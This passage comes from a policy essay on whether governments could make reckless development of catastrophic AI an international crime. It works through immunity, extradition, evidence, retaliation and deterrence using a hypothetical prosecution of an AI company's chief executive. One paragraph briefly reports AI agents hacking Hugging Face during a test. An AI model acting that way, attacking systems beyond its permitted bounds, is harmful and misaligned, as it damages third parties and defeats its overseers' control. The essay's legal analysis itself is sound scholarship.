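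In January, delegations suggested adding gender apartheid, forced marriage, the slave trade, starvation, environmental harm and colonial crimes to the convention. Russia wanted to add "unilateral coercive measures", a term that covers the heavy Western sanctions it is under. India told the legal committee in October 2026 that the convention should cover terrorist atrocities that meet the threshold for crimes against humanity, according to IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026). India is not on the United Nations' list of submissions, so it will probably have to propose this at the conference itself.

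Some of the convention's strongest supporters want few additions or none. Germany and Liechtenstein seemed reluctant in January to accept any new crime, and Switzerland asks in its *Proposals for Amendments to the Draft Articles on Prevention and Punishment* that the convention stay "firmly anchored" in existing norms. They have good reason to be cautious, because each addition gives another government grounds to stay out.

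AI is not among the additions that Just Security describes, and no government is known to have proposed a crime of dangerous AI development. If one did, negotiators would have to add to the list of prohibited acts and also change the requirement of an attack on a civilian population. The United States and China would also be suspicious if countries without an AI industry proposed a crime that mostly American and Chinese executives could commit, just as Western governments can see that Russia has them in mind when it wants to criminalise sanctions.

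Some of the existing proposals would create a further problem for State B. Several delegations want to rank jurisdictions, and India wants states to have priority in trying their own citizens. If an AI convention copied such a rule, State B might have to leave the prosecution of the chief executive to State A, which permits the project.

### What governments were willing to sign in 2026

An AI crime would need the United States and China to accept that foreign courts could imprison their citizens for work that their governments encourage. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned thirteen of the court's judges and prosecutors and then, on 9 October 2026, the court itself, as Akane (2026) told the General Assembly in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*.

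Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the United States wants the court to give up all jurisdiction over citizens of non-party states, even for crimes committed on a member's territory. The court could then not prosecute an American who trained a dangerous system in France, whatever France had ratified. The article strongly opposes the demand, which would probably require 110 ratifications because it would change the court's jurisdiction rather than its list of crimes. But it notes that none of the 125 members had publicly ruled out negotiating over the statute.

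The American position on AI is similar. President Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern it. This general statement is not yet a persistent objection to a particular rule, but a government with that policy could easily make one.

Other governments want more, though not criminal law. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). About a year separates the two preparatory sessions on crimes against humanity alone, and formal negotiations have not yet begun. An AI framework could be much looser than a treaty, and would probably have to be to meet that deadline.

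The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, is a better guide to what governments will accept. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies whose executives might one day be defendants could sign the text because it did not threaten them.

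The two leading powers have at least begun to talk. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. An unwritten promise about military AI is still far from a treaty that would let State B jail an American or Chinese chief executive.

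Governments that want to create the crime do not have to wait for either power. In October 1996 Canada invited other states to write a treaty against landmines within about a year, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty obliges members to impose criminal penalties for making or using mines on their territory. A group of worried governments could write an AI convention just as quickly. Like the landmine treaty, it would not bind the countries that mattered most, and with AI a single non-member could cause the catastrophe. But the convention would still cover any developer that needed a member's data centres, and State B would no longer be the only state with such a law.

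### A disaster or a pact

These histories may be too pessimistic a guide, because governments can act quickly after a shock. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, states adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere for years, and they signed a treaty banning them less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

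The test ban is the most hopeful example for AI, since the leading rivals made it themselves. If the United States and China agreed on a limit for AI development, they could take it to the Security Council, where only Britain, France or Russia could veto it. They would also have a new reason to support prosecutions, because each would worry about a company moving its chips to a third country and breaking the limit there. No powerful government would defend that company, so its executives would be in much the same position as pirates. The two powers might therefore write the first AI crime for everybody else and exempt their own programmes, as the Nuclear Terrorism Convention exempts armed forces.

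Shocks do not always push governments towards restraint. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has not yet loosened the limits on prosecuting the crime of aggression, and it led Finland, Poland and the Baltic states to leave the landmine treaty. If a Chinese AI system caused a disaster, the United States might respond by building a stronger one. Even when governments act quickly, they may not agree on a broader treaty. In 2001 the Security Council quickly ordered states to punish the financing of terrorism, but 25 years later there is still no comprehensive treaty against terrorism, largely because governments cannot agree on how to define it.

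AI has already produced smaller shocks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, then called for every country to make executives criminally liable "if their systems cause significant harm". A disaster would probably lead to a law of this kind, because lawmakers could cite victims and damage. Such a law would not cover a chief executive who took a 5% risk of catastrophe if no harm followed.

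A law passed after a disaster could not be used to punish the people who caused it unless their conduct was already a crime. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. Waiting would make agreement easier only if the next accident were bad enough to frighten the American and Chinese governments but left both able to negotiate, and nobody can control how severe that accident would be.

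## What a prosecuting state could and could not do

Suppose governments make the reckless development of catastrophic AI a crime that any state may try, and do so before the company starts training. State A opposed the rule and still permits the project. State B now has the authority to prosecute that it lacked, but to hold a trial it also needs a suspect, evidence and a government that can tolerate State A's anger.

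### Opening a file

The case might begin when a former employee takes the 5% estimate to a prosecutor in State B. A prosecutor can usually gather evidence while the chief executive is still abroad. German prosecutors open "structural investigations" into whole conflicts, such as the war in Syria, before they have a named suspect, so that a case is partly ready if a suspect turns up. State B could likewise interview former staff and save copies of the company's safety reports.

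Going further is harder, because many states will not try a foreigner for a crime committed abroad unless the person is on their territory. German law does not require the suspect's presence for the core international crimes, but prosecutors may drop a case if the suspect is abroad and unlikely to come. These rules work fairly well against a torturer who has settled in Berlin, but the chief executive may visit State B for only two days. The police would therefore need a warrant, preferably a secret one, before the chief executive arrives.

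The prosecutor may also need permission. In 2009 a London court issued a warrant for Tzipi Livni, a former Israeli foreign minister, and withdrew it on learning that she was not in Britain. Parliament then changed the law so that private complainants need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to obtain such a warrant. This check is sensible because anyone can allege that an AI company is endangering humanity, but it also gives State A an official to lobby.

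State A's own courts may have priority as well. In 2004 campaigners asked German prosecutors to investigate Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The federal prosecutor refused in February 2005, reasoning that the American authorities should act first and that nothing suggested they would not. No American court ever tried Rumsfeld. State B has less reason to wait, because State A permits the project and has no crime to investigate. But State A could open an inquiry under its workplace safety laws and ask State B to wait. State B should agree only if the inquiry concerns the danger to the public and could lead to a serious penalty.

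### Two oil executives in Stockholm

The obvious defendants are the people who could have stopped the training: the chief executive, the directors who approved it, and perhaps a minister who ordered it. State B could also charge the company if State B's law makes companies criminally liable, as French law does and German law does not. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in State B, though it might keep the company from doing business there.

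The closest precedent for trying executives is the Swedish case against Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, former leaders of the company once called Lundin Oil. Prosecutors accuse them of aiding grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003 in what is now South Sudan. They allege that the company asked Sudan's government to secure its oil area, knowing that the army and allied militias would have to take control of it by force. The court has postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because it needs more time for drafting (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). A defence lawyer considers anything but a complete acquittal unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026).

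Sweden needs universal jurisdiction for only one of the two defendants in the Lundin case. It can try Lundin on the ground of nationality because he is Swedish, but Schneiter is Swiss. In 2022 Sweden's Supreme Court allowed Schneiter's trial, although he did not live in Sweden, because the case was sufficiently connected to the country. An advocate interviewed by Chang (2026), in *Lundin Oil Case*, bases Swedish jurisdiction on the gravity of the alleged crimes and the link to Sweden. State B has no comparable link to the AI project, unless its courts count the danger to its own people as one.

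The case also shows how slow and expensive such a prosecution can be. Prosecutors opened the investigation in 2010 and brought charges in 2021. *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the trial took 243 days. *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet* (Andersen, 2026) describes it as the most extensive criminal trial in Swedish history and puts the defence's bill at up to 800 million kronor (tens of millions of dollars). If the court acquits, the state will probably have to pay most of that. Sweden can afford it, but a small state might reasonably hesitate to prosecute.

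Prosecutors have also asked the court to confiscate about 2.4 billion kronor from the company. Confiscation suits this case because the oil company had already profited from the field. An AI company may have earned nothing from a system still in training, which would leave State B little to confiscate.

### Ministers, laboratory heads and immunity

A minister or the head of a government laboratory, unlike a private executive, could claim immunity. International law protects state officials from the criminal courts of other states in two ways.

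| | Personal immunity (*ratione personae*) | Functional immunity (*ratione materiae*) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers | Any state official, serving or former |
| Acts covered | All acts, private and official | Official acts |
| How long it lasts | Until the person leaves office | Permanently |
| Exception for grave crimes? | No | Disputed |

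France's highest court ruled on both kinds of immunity on 25 July 2025. It cancelled an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he was still Syria's president when French judges issued it. It also let a case continue against a former governor of Syria's central bank, holding that functional immunity does not cover genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

The International Law Commission has argued about that exception for much of the time since it took up the subject in 2007. Its draft article 7, renumbered as article 6 in the final text, lists nine crimes for which functional immunity does not apply: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The Commission prefers to decide by consensus, but it approved this article by 23 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, on 28 April 2026 (Fedorov, Santalova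 and Buyankin, *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, 2026). It adopted the complete set of 17 articles on 15 May (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, 2026).

The articles are a proposal to governments, many of which deny that the exceptions are already law. Evgeny Zagaynov, the Commission's Russian member, counted 54 delegations that had discussed the article in the UN's legal committee. Eight said it reflected custom and 15 said it did not. Zagaynov opposed the article, and Fedorov and colleagues, who report his count, were his assistants. But the Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) supports his general point. It lists Brazil, Japan and the United States among the states that reject the exceptions as custom, and Austria, Chile and Spain among those that think custom is at least moving towards them.

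Critics also question the weight of the court decisions cited in support of the exceptions. According to a 2025 meeting record of the International Law Commission, Brazil complained that more than 90% of the national decisions in an earlier commentary came from developed countries. Mathias Forteau, a French member, pointed out that the list of recent criminal cases did not show whether the official's own government had claimed immunity. If it had not, the official's conviction does little to show whether such a claim would have failed. The criticism is fair, though the French ruling and similar German ones did address the question directly.

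Russia's objections have practical consequences. According to *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, Russia's representative told the UN's legal committee in October 2026 that states that insist on exceptions to officials' immunity cannot expect others to respect the immunity of their own officials, and that violations justify countermeasures. He cited a joint declaration with China. The same month, Russia and African governments agreed to work to strengthen the rules on officials' immunity, according to *Россия и Африка закрепили в декларации нормы об иммунитете должностных лиц* (2026), from the state news agency РИА Новости.

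State A's officials would have an even better argument than officials accused of torture, because the list does not include reckless AI development. The Commission could add crimes later, but its past reasoning weighs against adding this one. Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) gives two reasons why an earlier commentary left out several crimes, including piracy and terrorism. Either crimes against humanity already covered them, or they were mostly "transnational crimes", which states cooperate to suppress, rather than crimes under international law in the strict sense. An AI crime created by treaty would probably look transnational too.

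The model clause says that acting for a state is no defence, but it does not remove functional immunity, which prevents the trial at which a defence would be raised. In the Pinochet case, British judges could infer that the Torture Convention had removed a former president's immunity, because the convention defines torture as something done with official involvement, and immunity would have left hardly anyone to prosecute. Judges could not draw the same inference from an AI treaty, because most defendants would be private parties. The drafters should add a sentence that expressly removes functional immunity.

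The chief executive of a private company has neither kind of immunity. State A could try to claim the executive as its official, perhaps by pointing to a defence contract, but this would be risky. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice said that a state claiming immunity for one of its organs assumes responsibility for any wrongful act that organ committed. *Statement of the Chairperson of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) explains that the Commission's drafters considered writing this into the articles but thought it needed more study. If the court's statement applies, State A could not easily claim the chief executive as its official while calling the project a private matter.

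State B's own government could also prevent the arrest. When Livni visited London in October 2011, the British government certified that she was on a special mission, a kind of temporary diplomatic visit, which protected her from arrest. A minister in State B could similarly protect the chief executive by accepting them as a member of State A's delegation to an AI summit.

If State B arrested an official, the draft articles would require it to tell State A immediately, with enough information for State A to decide whether to invoke or waive immunity. Normally State B would have to give notice before taking any coercive measure. Fife says the drafters added an exception for cases where notice would jeopardise an investigation, as it surely would if the suspect had not yet travelled and could cancel the trip.

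### A request to State D

If the chief executive hears of the warrant and flies to State D instead, State B has to request extradition. Most countries extradite only for conduct that is a crime in both states, so the request would probably fail if State D had no AI offence of its own. This is a practical reason for a treaty to make every member criminalise the same conduct, even if customary international law already lets all of them prosecute it.

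Courts usually compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences, which gives prosecutors some flexibility in choosing charges. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, exposing the bank to penalties under American sanctions. Canada had no equivalent sanctions at the time, but a judge ruled in 2020 that the alleged deception would still be fraud in Canada. State B might similarly accuse the chief executive of lying to investors in State D about the 5% estimate. But a state that has a suspect extradited for one offence normally may not try them for another, so State B would be able to try the chief executive only for fraud.

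State A is unlikely to extradite the defendant because it permits the conduct, and many countries never extradite their own citizens. State B could hold a trial without the defendant present if its law allows this, as Italian law does. Human rights law generally entitles someone convicted this way to a fresh hearing, unless they knew about the trial and chose to stay away. A conviction might embarrass the company but would not put anyone in prison.

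### Evidence on a server in State A

One employee's copy of the estimate is a weak basis for a conviction, and most of the other evidence is in State A. Governments commonly refuse to help with foreign prosecutions when the conduct is legal at home or when disclosure would harm their security. Some also forbid people to cooperate directly with foreign prosecutors. A 2018 Chinese law, for example, bars people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal authorities without the government's approval.

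Police in State B might try to open the files on the company's server remotely. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets police in one member state open data stored in another with the consent of someone who has lawful authority to disclose it. The chief executive will presumably not consent, and a former employee probably has no such authority. If the police broke into the server without consent, State B would be exercising its power on State A's territory without State A's permission.

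Missing evidence can also help the defence. The chief executive could testify that later tests, which State A will not release, reduced the estimate to 0.1%. A court that could not examine the tests might have to acquit. State A could also release only the files that supported this account. This is another reason to make it an offence to go ahead without a proper assessment, at least if developers had to file their assessments somewhere outside State A.

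### Raids, sabotage and air strikes

Universal jurisdiction lets State B try the chief executive. It does not let State B's police enter State A, as the dispute over Eichmann's abduction showed, or give them any power over the data centre. A judge in State B could order the company to stop training, but nobody in State A would have to obey.

The rules on intervention and force apply to anything more drastic. A state may not coerce another state in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. If AI development had become an international crime, State A could no longer claim that the whole subject was its own affair, but State B would still need State A's consent to send in agents. Cyber sabotage could be more serious than unlawful intervention, because many governments consider it a use of force if it does damage comparable to that of a conventional attack. Wrecking the chips in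 a data center might qualify.

The UN Charter prohibits force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons that threatened Israel's existence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. State B would find it even harder to claim self-defence, because State A has no plan to attack anyone and the system has a 95% chance of harming nobody. Some would argue that a state should not have to wait for a catastrophe it cannot survive. That is a serious argument about the law of self-defence, but it is no stronger because State A's conduct is a crime.

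Governments have nonetheless used criminal charges to help justify force. When the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, one of its stated aims was to bring the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, to trial on drug charges. The UN General Assembly voted 75 to 20, with 40 abstentions, to deplore the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law, but an American court still convicted Noriega. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges. A powerful state could similarly use an AI crime to help justify force against a rival's data centre. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention states that it does not entitle a member to exercise jurisdiction on another member's territory, and the model clause should include a similar sentence.

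### Retaliation

A 1993 law let Belgian courts try war crimes committed anywhere by anyone, and Belgium later extended it to genocide and crimes against humanity. In 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans of crimes during the 1994 genocide, and few governments objected. Then complaints were filed under the law against Ariel Sharon, Israel's prime minister, and in 2003 against former President George H. W. Bush and General Tommy Franks, who had led the invasion of Iraq. That June Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, said that the United States would oppose further spending on NATO's new headquarters in Brussels until Belgium changed course. Belgium repealed the law in August. It still allows some prosecutions of foreigners for crimes abroad, but generally only if the suspect or the victim has a link to Belgium or a treaty requires Belgium to prosecute.

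Spain narrowed its universal jurisdiction law in two stages. Its judges had opened cases about Israeli, Chinese and American officials, and in 2009 parliament began requiring a Spanish victim, a suspect in Spain or some other relevant link to the country. The case about Tibet survived because one complainant had become a Spanish citizen. In February 2014 a judge ordered the arrest of the former Chinese president Jiang Zemin, China protested, and within weeks parliament had narrowed the law again. Spanish courts could now try foreigners for genocide and crimes against humanity only if they lived in Spain, or if they were there and Spain had refused to extradite them. Under the 2014 law, Spain could try the chief executive only if another state had first asked for extradition.

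The United States has since punished judges and prosecutors personally. In 2020 it imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor over an investigation that included American conduct in Afghanistan, and it lifted them the next year. It resumed sanctions in February 2025, after the court had issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, and by October 2026 it had sanctioned thirteen judges and prosecutors and the court itself. Nicolas Guillou, one of the sanctioned judges, who is French, has described how American companies closed his accounts and cancelled a hotel booking in France. National judges can be sanctioned too. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian supreme court judge who had overseen the trial of former President Jair Bolsonaro and issued orders against American social media companies. It removed the sanctions that December.

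China's response to Meng's arrest is probably the best guide to what would follow an arrest at State B's airport. Nine days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, whom it later accused of spying, and in 2019 it restricted imports of Canadian canola. Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors in September 2021 and flew home, and China released both men within hours. Canada is a rich country with powerful allies and was only carrying out another state's request, whereas State B has ten million people and would have started the case itself. State A could also cut off access to AI systems that State B's hospitals and ministries depend on.

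The case against the chief executive would therefore most likely end before an arrest, because a senior prosecutor refused consent or the executive stayed away. If the police made the arrest, the case would be most vulnerable in the following weeks, while State A was threatening reprisals and the evidence was still thin. A treaty might forbid State B to trade the executive for concessions, but if a prosecutor dropped the case and said the evidence was insufficient, the treaty's other members could hardly disprove it. The trial could well go ahead, and a conviction is plausible, if State B belonged to a large group of states that had promised to share the losses from retaliation and a senior employee had brought out the company's records.

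### Travel, prison and secrecy

An endangerment offence has to work before the disaster, because no court would survive human extinction. But a training run may take only two months, while a trial may take many years. Arresting the chief executive would not stop the training either, since a deputy could take over, although the deputy would then know that continuing was a crime. The offence would therefore have to work mostly by deterring people from starting.

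The threat of prison may not deter the chief executive much. At Langer and Eason's rate of one trial for every 32 complaints or investigations, a ten-year sentence would amount to an expected punishment of less than four months. A trial would be more likely in a case with strong evidence and less likely in one against a powerful state. The chief executive has also already accepted a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would probably kill them too, so a 3% chance of prison may not change their course.

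Still, people do not treat all risks alike, and the loss of free travel is certain and immediate in a way that extinction is not. A warrant can restrict someone who never stands trial. Vladimir Putin, whom the International Criminal Court wants over the deportation of Ukrainian children, stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, a member of the court. In 2024 he visited Mongolia, also a member, and its government did not arrest him. Putin could send his foreign minister to South Africa, but a chief executive who has to win over foreign investors and customers may find it harder to send someone else. A company's directors and lenders might also object to a project that kept its leaders from traveling. The threat of a warrant would work best if many states adopted the crime and applied it predictably, and if the company faced that threat before it had spent billions on the training run.

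However, McKinnon concedes that criminalisation might drive dangerous work into secrecy. The largest training runs would be difficult to hide, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. But a company could hide the danger much more easily, by telling its staff never to write down a probability of catastrophe and by no longer publishing safety tests. Outsiders would then know less than they do now, and other developers could not learn from the company's mistakes. If the threat of prosecution deterred only one project in fifty and led the rest to conceal their test results, it would probably do more harm than good.

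Competition law offers a model for a partial remedy. Members of a price-fixing cartel also have a strong incentive to keep quiet, so many authorities promise immunity from prosecution to the first one that confesses. An AI statute could similarly protect a developer that reported an alarming estimate and paused training until a regulator had reviewed it. Only developers that hid the estimate or kept training without waiting for the review would face charges, which would give the chief executive a reason to record the 5% estimate.

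Such a promise would not help if the work moved into government. A company worried about its executives could ask State A to take over the project and make them officials. They would probably gain functional immunity, and State A could classify the risk estimates as military secrets. A rule meant to deter reckless companies would then have encouraged a secret state programme, and foreign courts could not try its staff. This is another reason for the treaty to remove functional immunity expressly, although governments with their own AI programmes would be the least willing to agree.
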